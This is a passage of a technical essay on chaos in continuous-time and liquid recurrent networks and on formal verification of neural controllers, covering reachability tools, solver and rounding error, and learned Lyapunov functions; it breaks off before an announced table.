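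The update gate multiplies the whole right-hand side, so it can't move a resting point, and in simulations it doesn't change where a gradual onset of chaos occurs. But it does slow the chaos: as the gate becomes more like an on-off switch, many neurons nearly freeze and the growth rates of small disturbances move towards zero. In the limit of a perfect switch, with the output gate held half open, the network is marginally stable for $g$ between 2 and about 6.2, so disturbances neither grow nor die away. An adaptive time constant can therefore greatly extend the prediction horizon, which is the best argument here for the liquid design.

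The output gate has the opposite effect. If it is sensitive enough, chaos appears suddenly for $g$ between about 1.63 and 2, where the silent state is still stable. Typical starting states then lead to chaotic activity, which eventually dies out in a finite network but lasts longer in larger ones. An engineer who checked only the eigenvalues at the silent state would miss this chaos. Near the transition, even a constant input can push a quiet network into chaos, so input doesn't always suppress chaos as it did in the work of Rajan and colleagues.

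The LTC is not quite a special case of this model. Its function $f$ speeds up the pull towards $A$ but leaves the original leak alone, and it has no separate output gate. The thresholds therefore do not carry over. It is still easy to see that a liquid network can come as close as one likes to a chaotic one, because the construction that turned network A into a liquid network works for any number of neurons. Give the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ the positive weight $2|J_{ij}|/A$, let it pull towards $A$ or $-A$ according to the sign of $J_{ij}$, and set the neuron's resting potential to $-\sum_j J_{ij}$. The result is

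$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -(1+e_i)\,x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\tanh x_j, \qquad 0 \le e_i \le \frac{2}{A}\sum_j|J_{ij}|$$

For 1,000 neurons with $g = 1.5$ and $A = 1{,}000$, the extra leak $e_i$ never exceeds about 0.08. The silent state is still unstable, and as $A$ increases, the equations approach those of the chaotic network. Both LTC theorems hold whether or not the network is chaotic.

### Trajectory length

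The designers of liquid networks measured a different kind of sensitivity and counted it as an advantage. Hasani and colleagues wanted to compare expressive power, meaning how complicated a pattern a network of a given size can produce. They built neural ODEs, CT-RNNs and LTCs around the same function $f$, with random weights, and fed them the inputs $\sin t$ and $\cos t$, which together trace a circle. They then projected the activity of the hidden neurons onto the two directions in which it varied most and measured the length of the resulting curve $z(t)$:

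$$\ell = \int \left\|\frac{dz}{dt}\right\|dt$$

If the network turns a circle, which is a simple input, into a long curve with many bends, it has separated many points on the circle, and a final layer can use those differences to compute a complicated function. Raghu and co-authors introduced curve length as a measure in 2017 for ordinary deep networks, where it can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

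LTCs produced longer and more complicated curves than the other two models in nearly every setting. The exceptions were networks with several layers and either ReLU or hard-tanh (a tanh made of straight lines) activations, where curve length grew exponentially from layer to layer for neural ODEs and CT-RNNs but more slowly for LTCs. Length grew linearly with the number of neurons per layer and faster than linearly with the variance of the weights. It hardly depended on the choice of solver.

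Hasani and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the expected length and use them to explain why LTCs produce longer curves than the other models. But a larger lower bound does not prove that a curve is longer. The bounds also grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps the solver takes per input sample, which with tanh averaged 0.56 for neural ODEs, 4.13 for CT-RNNs and 9.19 for LTCs. This exponential dependence is hard to reconcile with the finding that the measured length barely changes from one solver to another.

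Trajectory length measures how far one trajectory travels while the input changes, whereas the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two trajectories with the same input separate. The neuron $dx/dt = -x + Ku$ traces a curve 100 times longer with $K = 100$ than with $K = 1$, but its exponent is −1 in both cases. Similarly, dividing all the activities of a chaotic network by 1,000, and rescaling the equations to match, makes its trajectory 1,000 times shorter but leaves its exponents unchanged. The longer curves of LTCs are therefore not evidence that they are chaotic. They do suggest that LTCs are less robust, since a network that turns small changes of input into large changes of state will usually do the same with errors in the input.

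### After training

Training changes the weights, so a trained network is no longer random. Engelken and colleagues took a chaotic network of 200 neurons with $g = 1.5$ and trained it to produce a sine wave using FORCE, a method that adjusts the output weights while feeding the output back into the network. Training reduced the largest Lyapunov exponent to zero, and the trajectory became a single closed loop.

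Training can turn a network's chaotic activity into a reliable pattern. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026), an initially chaotic network learns to trace a figure eight. After 500 training steps, the first few peaks of a neuron's activity are about one period apart, but the later ones vary in shape and timing. By the end of training, the activity repeats exactly. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory of random networks to cover slow learning through feedback, and predicts how the output evolves as the network passes from chaos to reliable activity.

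Other tasks lead to other kinds of order. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) reports that networks trained to remember a sequence of signals settle near one stable resting point for each sequence. The training method also affects stability. Engelken and colleagues used three methods to train networks of 500 neurons to respond to an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. Full-FORCE produced the most stable networks. It adjusts all the recurrent weights so that each neuron's activity matches that of its counterpart in a separate "teacher" network.

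Successful training therefore often removes chaos, at least on the task itself. This is encouraging for the designers, although none of these networks was liquid. It does not guarantee that a network will never be chaotic, because a Lyapunov exponent is an average along simulated trajectories, and the network may behave differently with other starting states or inputs. Engelken and colleagues add that a negative exponent covers only very small disturbances. A larger one may push the network into a different pattern of activity, and they report that trained networks often have several such patterns.

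### A chaotic network can stay in a safe set

Chaos makes it hard to prove safety by following trajectories. With a Lyapunov exponent of 1, a set of starting states 0.001 wide stretches to a width of about 1 after 6.9 time units, even if the verifier computes the reachable set exactly. Enclosing the set in simple shapes makes the computed set larger still, which is known as the wrapping effect.

A proof can sometimes establish safety without following trajectories. It is enough to find a set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe states, and to show that the state can't cross the set's boundary outwards. The sign argument that bounds a liquid neuron's state has this form, and it works even when the motion inside the set is chaotic.

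The 1988 network with 1,000 neurons and $g = 1.5$ is a useful test. Suppose a steering command equals the average of all the activities. Nobody could predict the command far ahead, but it is easy to bound. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square activity, which is never smaller than the size of the average. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} \le -r + \|J\|$$

and the norm $\|J\|$ of a large random matrix of this kind is about $2g$, or 3. If $r$ starts below 3, it stays below about 3, and so does the command in either direction.

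Bounding the neurons one at a time gives a much weaker result. The absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to about 38, so this method shows only that each activity, and therefore the average, stays within about 38 of zero. In a network four times as large, this bound doubles to about 76, while the bound from the whole weight matrix stays at 3.

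## Computing every state a network can reach

In the chaotic network above, the state stayed in a fixed set for all time, so there was no need to follow trajectories. Often no known set of this kind is small enough to exclude the bad states, and the alternative is to follow the trajectories. Simulation can't cover them all, because it runs one starting state at a time and there are infinitely many. Deterministic reachability tools therefore move a whole set of starting states forward at once.

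A reachability tool encloses the starting set in a simple shape, computes where the equations carry that shape over a short time step, and enlarges the result by a proven bound on what the calculation left out. It then repeats the process from the enlarged shape. If no shape touches a bad state before the time horizon, the system is safe for that period. Because the problem is so hard in the worst case, every such tool must sometimes stop without an answer.

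### Shapes and their errors

The simplest shape is a box, but a box doesn't record how the variables move together. In the earlier example, the steering command was the difference between two identical neurons, so it was exactly zero, but the box allowed any value from -0.2 to 0.2.

A zonotope keeps some of that information. It has a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_j$, its generators:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_j \beta_j g_j \;:\; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

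If the two neurons share an unknown starting value between 0 and 0.2, the centre is (0.1, 0.1) and the only generator is (0.1, 0.1). The two coordinates are equal for every $\beta$, so the command is zero. Applying a linear map to the centre and each generator gives the zonotope's exact image. A star set adds linear inequalities on the factors $\beta_j$, so it can also represent a zonotope with slices cut off, which is useful for ReLU layers.

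Functions like tanh bend straight edges, so the tool must also bound the error. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that contains the error. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) use the standard proof method, guessing an interval and then checking that it contains the error.

Take the leaky neuron $dx/dt = -x$ with $x(0) = 1$ and a step of 0.1. Use the polynomial $1 - t$ and guess that the error lies between −0.001 and 0.006. The true solution satisfies

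$$x(t) = 1 - \int_0^t x(s)\,ds$$

Putting the polynomial and the guessed interval into the right-hand side gives errors between −0.0006 and 0.0051. Because this range lies inside the guess, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true error stays within the guess for the whole step. The actual error at the end is 0.0048. A guess of 0 to 0.004 would fail because the calculation returns errors of up to 0.005, so the tool would have to widen the guess and try again.

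### The wrapping effect

Repeated enclosure can make the computed set grow even when the true set does not. The equations

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

rotate every state around the origin at a constant distance. A square of starting states keeps its size but tilts. After an eighth of a turn, the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. This box has corners that no trajectory reaches, and the next step rotates those corners too. After eight such steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$ times as wide.

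Shorter steps make this worse. With 360 steps of one degree, the box ends up about 480 times as wide as the square, and as the steps shrink further, the factor approaches $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535. A zonotope avoids the problem here because its generators rotate with the square. In a nonlinear system, however, each step adds new generators for the error. The tool must eventually merge some of them to save memory, which brings back a milder form of the wrapping effect.

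CORA, a general reachability library from 2015, uses zonotopes. NNVODE (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2022) was the first deterministic tool made for neural ODEs. It used star sets for ordinary network layers and called CORA for nonlinear differential equations, and it later became part of a larger tool, NNV 2.0. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) compared CORA and NNV 2.0 with a new method based on boxes. On a two-variable neural ODE with spiral trajectories, CORA took 25 seconds to compute a set with an average width of 0.467. NNV 2.0 took 4.2 seconds and its set was slightly wider, at 0.507. The box method took only 0.3 seconds, but its set was much wider, at 2.031.

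The box method did better on a five-variable CT-RNN, where its width was 0.030, compared with 0.040 for NNV 2.0 and 0.022 for CORA. The measure slightly overstates the size of NNV 2.0's star set, because Sayed and colleagues used the volume of a box drawn around it. Still, boxes are clearly a poor fit for rotating systems, though they are adequate for some others.

### Mixed monotonicity

The fast boxes come from a method based on mixed monotonicity. The lower edge of the box in variable $i$ should move at the lowest rate that the equation allows along that edge, and the upper edge at the highest. To find these rates, the tool has to know whether an increase in each other variable raises or lowers the rate of change of variable $i$. It works in three steps:

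1. CORA computes a rough enclosure of every state up to the final time, and interval arithmetic bounds each entry of the Jacobian inside it.
2. The tool builds a function $g(x, \hat x)$ that equals the original right-hand side $f(x)$ when $\hat x = x$. Apart from each variable's effect on itself, $g$ never falls as $x$ rises, and it never rises as $\hat x$ rises. If a Jacobian entry can take either sign, a linear correction fixes the sign, at the cost of a looser box.
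3. A numerical solver follows the lower corner $x$ and the upper corner $\hat x$ together, using $dx/dt = g(x, \hat x)$ and $d\hat x/dt = g(\hat x, x)$.

Solving these $2n$ equations once gives the box at the final time. The method needs CORA for its first step, so it does not replace the older tool.

Readable neuron equations make $g$ easier to find. In a CT-RNN, increasing the state of neuron $j$ always pushes neuron $i$ in the direction given by the sign of $W_{ij}$, because tanh never decreases. One can therefore write down $g$ by reading the signs of the weights, without the rough enclosure or the correction. The same is true of a liquid neuron if its synapses pull it only towards the two ends of the interval that confines it.

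The resulting box can still be very loose. For network A, the two-neuron oscillator, the upper corner obeys

$$\frac{d\overline{x}}{dt} = -\overline{x} + 2\tanh\overline{x} - 2\tanh\underline{y}, \qquad \frac{d\overline{y}}{dt} = -\overline{y} + 2\tanh\overline{x} + 2\tanh\overline{y}$$

where a line above or below a variable marks the upper or lower edge of its interval. If the starting box is centred on the origin, $\underline{y} = -\overline{y}$, so the term $-2\tanh\underline{y}$ equals $2\tanh\overline{y}$. These are then exactly the equations of network B, which turns hard to one side and stays there. The method therefore returns the same boxes for both networks.

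If both neurons start within 0.1 of zero, the box extends to 1.33 in every direction after one time unit. Network B does reach its corner, but in network A no neuron gets further than about 0.35 from zero. Dividing the starting square into a 10-by-10 grid lowers the bound for network A to about 0.5, but requires 100 calculations instead of one.

The row-sum test for contraction helps explain this looseness. In a CT-RNN, neuron $i$'s leak and the absolute values of its incoming weights limit how fast its interval can widen, so the boxes shrink if the network passes the test. If it fails, the boxes may grow even if the network contracts. In the two-neuron family with $g = 0.75$ and no input, every trajectory converges to zero, but a small starting box grows until it reaches about 1.29 on either side.

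### Splitting and retrying

TNODEV, the verifier by Sayed and colleagues, compensates for loose boxes by dividing the starting set. It first simulates trajectories from the corners, the centre and some random points of the set. If a trajectory ends in an unsafe state, the tool reports it as a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it computes a box for the whole starting set. If the box lies inside the safe set, the proof is complete. If not, the tool cuts the starting set in half along one variable, puts both halves in a queue, and repeats the calculation for each.

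If either half fails too, the tool cuts it again, and it keeps cutting any cell that fails. When the queue is empty, every cell is safe, so the whole starting set is safe. If cells remain after 5,000 rounds or two hours, the tool stops. Sayed and colleagues define safety by the state at one final time, so a trajectory could pass through a bad state earlier and still count as safe. Covering the whole period requires checking the earlier times as well.

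They compared three rules for choosing the variable to cut. The simplest picks the widest side of the cell. The sensitivity rule multiplies each side's width by the largest effect the variable can have on any rate of change. The trial rule shifts the cell slightly along each variable in turn and recomputes the box, which requires $n$ extra reachability calculations per cut.

| System | State variables | Widest side | Sensitivity | Trial shifts |
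|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, linear | 2 | 31 | 29 | no proof |
| Spiral, nonlinear | 2 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Fixed-point CT-RNN | 5 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| Cruise control, linear car model | 8 | 15 | 7 | no proof |
| Cruise control, nonlinear car model | 8 | 41 | 37 | no proof |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037 | 63 | no proof |

The numbers are rounds of the loop. Fourteen of the 18 runs ended in a proof, and all four failures used trial shifts. Fewer rounds do not always mean less time. For cruise control with the nonlinear car model, the sensitivity rule took 29.6 minutes and the widest-side rule took 20.0 minutes.

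The cartpole result is the most relevant to liquid networks. A CT-RNN with eight neurons pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright, and the sensitivity rule cut the proof time from 2.7 minutes to 56 seconds. The proof is sound and covers a closed loop containing a continuous-time network, but only for a tiny starting set, in which every variable is within 0.0001 of a fixed value.

The eight neurons account for eight of the 12 state variables. The cruise controller has 100 hidden neurons but adds no state variables, because it is a feedforward network that keeps nothing from one moment to the next. All eight state variables in that example describe the two cars. A continuous-time controller is therefore harder to verify, per neuron, than a feedforward one. The 19-neuron driving controller would add 19 state variables to those describing the car.

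The computation needed for splitting grows quickly as variables are added. Halving all $n$ sides of a box gives $2^n$ cells, which is 4 for two variables, 4,096 for 12 and 524,288 for 19. Halving every side again multiplies the number by the same factor. With the sensitivity rule, only 32 cells were needed to prove the cartpole safe. Halving five sides once gives the same number, so most directions did not need cutting.

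A good rule for choosing which directions to split works when errors grow mostly along a few directions. In the chaotic networks that Engelken and colleagues studied, the number of directions in which errors grow is proportional to the number of neurons, so splitting only those directions would still require exponentially many cells.

### How a proof reached 1,690 dimensions

Sayed and colleagues also report proofs for networks with up to 1,690 state variables, which seems to contradict this. These networks classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Convolutional layers turn the image into a list of numbers, a differential equation transforms the list, and a final layer gives a score for each digit. Each proof must show that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by up to half a grey level (0.5/255).

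| State variables | Tool | Images proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | NNV 2.0 | 49 of 50 | 10.8 |
| 676 | TNODEV | 29 of 50 | 2.2 |
| 1,690 | NNV 2.0 | 50 of 50 | 166.4 |
| 1,690 | TNODEV | 30 of 50 | 0.83 |

The differential equation in these classifiers is linear, $dx/dt = Ax + b$, and has an exact solution:

$$x(T) = Mx(0) + c, \qquad M = e^{AT}$$

Here $e^{AT}$ is a matrix exponential and $c$ is a fixed vector. Evaluating the equation therefore takes one matrix multiplication, with no time steps whose errors must be bounded. NNV 2.0 applies the equation to a star set exactly. TNODEV encloses the result in a box only once, but this makes the set about seven times as wide in the smaller network and eight times as wide in the larger.

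That widening explains the 20-image gap between the two tools on each network, since NNV 2.0 handled all the other layers in both cases. If the permitted change doubles to 1/255, TNODEV proves only one image of 50 on each network. In results published in 2022, NNVODE proved 49 and 50 at that size. Neither tool split the starting set in this comparison, and halving the range of each of an image's 784 pixels would produce about $10^{236}$ cells.

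Sayed and colleagues first tried mixed monotonicity on these classifiers, but it verified no images when all the pixels could change, which they attribute to the wrapping effect. When only one pixel could change, it verified some images, taking about 26 minutes each. The same 1,690 variables were therefore manageable only with an exact solution.

A liquid network has no such exact solution, because its equation multiplies the state by a function of the state. The MNIST results are therefore a poor guide to how large a liquid network these tools could verify, and the 12-variable cartpole is a better one.

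### The methods of 2026

Most tools for nonlinear systems approximate each function by a Taylor polynomial around the centre of the current set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this limits how wide the set can be. The function tanh is smooth for real inputs but becomes infinite at the imaginary number $i\pi/2$, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within $\pi/2$ (about 1.57) of zero. If the set is wider than that, raising the polynomial's degree eventually makes the bound worse. Sigmoids, which liquid networks use in their synapses, have the same problem, and the limit is narrower for steeper sigmoids.

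Chebyshev polynomials approximate a function over a whole interval instead of around one point. Unlike Taylor polynomials, they have no limit on the width of the set, and the degree they need grows only linearly with that width. For the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. Xie and Alanwar combine these polynomials with polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products of the factors. The points $(\beta, \beta^2)$, for example, form a parabola that an ordinary zonotope cannot represent.

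In tests on closed loops, the new method proved some safety properties that Taylor polynomials left undecided. The choice of method makes no difference when the system's equations are themselves polynomials, and the two methods gave identical results in 280 paired runs on two such systems.

Shen and Chou sped up the calculation by using Taylor models with only linear terms and a few quadratic ones. Each model takes about $n^2$ numbers, and a graphics processor can compute many reachable sets in parallel. The calculation is also differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to shrink the reachable set. This makes the network easier to verify without anyone having to interpret its neurons. They tested the tool on systems with up to 72 state variables and used it to plan the motion of a real robot pushing an object.

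Another way to keep sets small is to follow them for fewer steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines a forward calculation from the starting states with a backward calculation from the bad states. The backward calculation finds every state that could lead to a bad one within a few steps. The system is safe if the forward set never contains a bad state and, at its last step, does not overlap the backward set.

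They tested this on three systems from the annual ARCH-COMP competition, which provides standard problems for verifying neural controllers. For a simple car with four state variables, controlled over 50 steps, they computed 47 steps forward and three backward. With the largest controller, the time to prove that the car avoids bad states fell from 2,928 to 409 seconds. The speedup was smaller for an aircraft with six state variables, where the time fell from 7,223 to 4,182 seconds. On the easiest system, the backward calculation took more time than it saved.

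Akinwande and colleagues also varied the size of the feedforward controllers. With four times as many neurons, the forward calculation took 2.2 times as long for the car and only 3 per cent longer for the aircraft. These results are encouraging for large controllers but do not carry over to continuous-time networks, where each extra neuron adds a state variable.

Of the 2026 methods, the one in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is the closest to recurrent controllers, and it is exact. It uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. Such a factor can represent whether a ReLU is on or off, so a single hybrid zonotope covers every combination of on and off without over-approximation. A ReLU needs one of these factors at each time step where its input could have either sign.

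Zhang and Xu's example has two carts joined by springs, with four state variables. One recurrent network of four units models the carts, and another of eight units controls them. After five steps, the exact set of reachable states needs nine two-valued factors, which allow up to 512 combinations. Zhang and Xu can limit the number of these factors and replace the remaining ReLUs with triangles that enclose them. This makes the calculation faster but the set looser. The method applies to discrete-time ReLU networks, so using it on a liquid network would first require approximating the network's continuous-time behavior in discrete steps and approximating its sigmoids.

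All these tools produce results that hold for every starting state in the set. GoTube, built by the designers of liquid networks and their colleagues, instead samples trajectories and gives a statistical guarantee.

### The equation, the solver and the arithmetic

A proof about the exact solution of a differential equation may not hold for the solver that a computer runs. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that mislead a network. Huang and co-authors found in 2020 that stronger attacks broke much of the unusual robustness that neural ODEs had seemed to have. That apparent robustness occurred only with adaptive solvers, which choose their own step sizes, and may have arisen because these solvers disrupt the gradients that attacks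 rely on.

Zeqiri and colleagues criticise NNVODE for ignoring the solver, and their own tool, GAINS, verifies the solver's steps instead. This is difficult because an adaptive solver picks each step size from an estimate of its error, which depends on the state, so a set of states leads to a continuous range of step sizes. They modified the solver so that after each step it can only multiply the step size by a fixed number, keep it, or divide it by that number. This rule allows at most nine combinations of time and step size after two steps.

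The number of possible sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the run, but many of them reach the same point in time with the same step size. GAINS merges these and encloses their states in one box. This reduces the computing time from the order of $e^d + e^T$ to the order of $d + T^2\log^2 T$, where $d$ is the number of state variables and $T$ is the length of the run. The reduction made it possible to analyse image classifiers and hospital records, whereas earlier work had handled only a few dimensions. The formula does not measure how tight the resulting bounds are.

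Many newer guarantees are also about discrete steps. Zhang and Xu verify recurrent networks that are discrete to begin with. Akinwande and colleagues update the state with simple Euler steps, and their model includes a disturbance that an engineer could make large enough to cover the Euler error. Xie and Alanwar verify the steps of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, a common method that is much more accurate than Euler's. They explain that their proofs can be extended to the exact solution by adding a proved bound on the solver's error at each step and another for the times between steps.

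The 2025 paper by the group behind TNODEV derives a bound of this kind for the coarsest possible solver. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, compare a neural ODE $dx/dt = f(x)$ at time 1 with a single Euler step, $u + f(u)$, which is also one block of a residual network. They write the difference as

$$\varepsilon(u) = \tfrac12 f'(x)\,f(x)$$

where $f'$ is the Jacobian of $f$ and $x$ is some unknown state along the trajectory from $u$. Bounding this expression over every state the trajectory could pass through gives an error set. If the output of one model stays safe after the error set enlarges it, the other model is safe too.

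For example, if a leaky neuron has $f(x) = -x$ and starts between 0.8 and 1, an Euler step to time 1 always gives 0. The neuron's states up to time 1 lie between 0.294 and 1, so the error is between 0.147 and 0.5, and the neuron's true activity at time 1 must be in that same range. The actual range is 0.294 to 0.368. The bound is wide because the step is as long as the neuron's time constant. Computing the bound also requires enclosing the neural ODE's trajectories first, so the method still needs a reachability tool for the differential equation.

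The printed formula is not quite right for several variables, because each variable may need a different $x$. In the rotating system above, starting at (1, 0) gives an error of length 0.486, but the formula gives exactly 0.5 for every state on the trajectory. The method still works if the error set is convex, like a box or a zonotope, because the true error is a weighted average of the formula's values.

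A tool designed to work with the exact solution can still introduce solver error. TNODEV's theorem requires the exact motion of the box's two corners, but the tool computes this motion with a numerical solver. Suppose the upper corner obeys $dx/dt = x$ and starts at 1. At time 1 it should be at 2.718, but the Euler method with steps of 0.1 puts it at 2.594, below a state that the system reaches. Good solvers make far smaller errors, but a complete proof has to bound them and enlarge the box by that bound. The guess-and-check method for Taylor models accounts for this error at every step.

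Neither kind of proof is enough by itself for a car with a liquid controller, because the controller runs in solver steps while the car moves continuously. In Shen and Chou's model of the closed loop, the controller's command stays constant over each short control interval while a differential equation describes the machine's motion. This structure is right for the car, but a liquid controller would also need its neurons' states carried from one interval to the next, using the same solver steps as the deployed software. The cartpole benchmark treats both the neurons and the cart as continuous, so its proof is about the equations, and a controller that runs in steps needs an additional error bound.

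Rounding can make computed bounds wrong even when a proof covers the right solver steps. Adding 0.1 ten times in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999, which is slightly too low as an upper bound on the sum of ten numbers that are each at most 0.1. A rigorous tool avoids this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Xie and Alanwar checked their computed sets against large numbers of random simulations and found no violations. This is good evidence that the program works, but it does not bound the rounding errors.

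The deployed controller also rounds, and the effect depends on the network's dynamics. If a network contracts at a rate of 0.5 and rounding adds an error of $10^{-15}$ per unit of time, the total error never exceeds $2\times10^{-15}$, which is negligible beside any realistic safety margin. In a chaotic network, the same errors grow exponentially. A small controller may also run on a chip that uses 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three decimal digits. In that case, even a contracting network needs an explicit allowance for rounding.

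## Lyapunov functions found and checked by computer

A reachability proof covers only the period up to its time horizon, while a proof that uses a Lyapunov function covers all future time. Such a function $V$ is zero at one equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every trajectory. The University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* compares a system with a Lyapunov function to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there.

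For a system $dx/dt = f(x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the present state, so a checker can examine each state without following any trajectory. If $V$ falls throughout a bounded region where $V < c$, except at the equilibrium, then a trajectory that starts in the region can't leave it and must converge to the equilibrium. If all the unsafe states lie outside the region, the trajectory never reaches them.

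The difficulty is finding $V$. Hopfield's energy function requires symmetric weights, which training rarely produces. Simple equations do not necessarily help. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo studied the system

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y$$

The system $\dot{x} = -x + xy$, $\dot{y} = -y$ settles to the origin, because $y$ decays and, once $y$ is below 1, $x$ decays too. Yet provably no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 10$, $x$ rises to about 810 before it falls, and a Lyapunov function must decrease the whole time. The function $\ln(1+x^2) + y^2$ works, but nothing in the equations suggests a logarithm.

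### Propose, check and correct

Most current methods therefore search for Lyapunov functions by computer. A learner proposes a function, usually a neural network, and a checker looks for a state where the function is not positive or does not decrease. If the checker finds one, the learner adds it to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when the checker proves that no such state exists.

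Two leaky neurons are enough to show the loop at work. Neuron $y$ drives neuron $x$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 3\tanh y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y$$

Let the learner choose among functions of the form $V = x^2 + ky^2$, with one trainable number $k$. Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2x^2 + 6x\tanh y - 2ky^2$$

The learner first proposes $k = 1$. The checker tries the state (1, 1) and finds that $V$ rises there, at a rate of 0.57. To make it fall at that state, $k$ must exceed 1.28, so the learner proposes 1.5. The checker now finds that $V$ rises at (0.3, 0.2), which requires $k$ to exceed 2.19. The learner proposes 3. Since $\tanh y$ is never larger in size than $y$,

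$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -2x^2 + 6|x||y| - 6y^2 = -2\big(|x| - 1.5|y|\big)^2 - 1.5y^2$$

This is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the search is over. Only the last line is a proof, since the function with $k = 1.5$ also passed the test at (1, 1) but was not a valid Lyapunov function. For a neural $V$, the checker replaces this algebra with proven bounds over small regions, a task that is co-NP-complete in the worst case.

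In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, each together with a Lyapunov function. After the first stage of training, all the sampled trajectories settled, but none of the Lyapunov functions passed the formal check. The controllers may have been good at that stage, but those functions could not be used to prove it. The full procedure, which then trains on counterexamples, succeeded every time.

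The loop also needs a sensible starting point. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the controller to imitate a classical linear one, because a random controller often makes the machine unstable, and then there is no stability for $V$ to certify. They next train $V$ alone, and finally train both together. They can also build $V$ so that it is positive for any weights, for example as half the squared distance between $G(x)$ and $G(0)$, where $G$ is a network that never maps two different states to the same point. The checker then only has to verify that $V$ falls.

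### Which starting states the proof covers

A checker normally searches a box, but the box is not necessarily a region of attraction. In the two-neuron example, suppose the checker has examined only states where $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1. $V = x^2 + 3y^2$ falls throughout this box, but a trajectory that starts at (1, 1) immediately leaves it for states the checker has not examined, because $x$ is rising at a rate of 1.28.

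The remedy is to certify only the states where $V$ is below its lowest value on the edge of the box. Here that value is 1, so the certified region is the ellipse $x^2 + 3y^2 < 1$, which fills 45 per cent of the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli study systems that move in discrete steps and could jump over the edge, so they use the lowest value of $V$ over a ring around the box, wide enough that every jump out of the box lands in it. To enlarge the region without retraining, they extend the check outwards ring by ring.

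There is a second gap, at the equilibrium itself. At (0.001, 0.001), $V$ falls at a rate of only 0.000002, and the rate shrinks to zero at the origin. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, identifies this vanishing margin as the reason a neural approximation finds it hard to keep falling. (Liu also proves that, for a class of systems, suitable neural functions exist on regions that grow to fill the whole region of attraction.)

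Rounding makes such a small margin hard to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how earlier contests allowed a numerical tolerance on counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both counted as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on a tolerance of 0.0001 in the network's outputs still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Near an equilibrium, that tolerance is far larger than the margin being checked.

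Checkers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The proof then shows that the state comes close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it. Engineers call this practical stability, and it is usually enough for a drone that has to hover. In Li and colleagues' precise version, if $V$ falls wherever it lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$, and no trajectory escapes through the edge of the box, then every trajectory that starts with $V$ below $c_2$ enters the smaller set where $V$ is below $c_1$ and stays there.

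### Hyperlyve

Hyperlyve seems to be the fastest published checker for piecewise linear candidates. Yarbrough and colleagues extended it in November 2026 from networks with one hidden layer to deep ones. It checks each flat-sided region on which the ReLU network $V$ has a constant slope. Only $f$ is nonlinear within a region, and bounding $f$ alone is easier than bounding $V$ and $f$ together.

The program lists the regions by starting in one and crossing each of its sides in turn, which switches the neuron responsible for that side on or off. It repeats this from each new region until it finds no more. In a deep network, the second layer subdivides each first-layer region independently, so many processors can share the work without exchanging messages.

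For the system of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, an early candidate with eight neurons divided the plane into 16 regions, and ten of them contained a violation. Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every failing region, so the learner gets more counterexamples from each check. For an early candidate on another system, Hyperlyve and two rival checkers each found a first failure in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve had found 221 failures after 12 seconds.

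Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve lists regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. That figure matches their result against the slower of two rivals on a 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance network, where Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and the rivals took 350 and 1,212. A rival was slightly faster on three of the eight test networks, but those three all had few regions. Hyperlyve's advantage is clearest on large problems. It listed 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while both rivals ran out of time after an hour.

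The next table gives the average time for the whole loop, including training.

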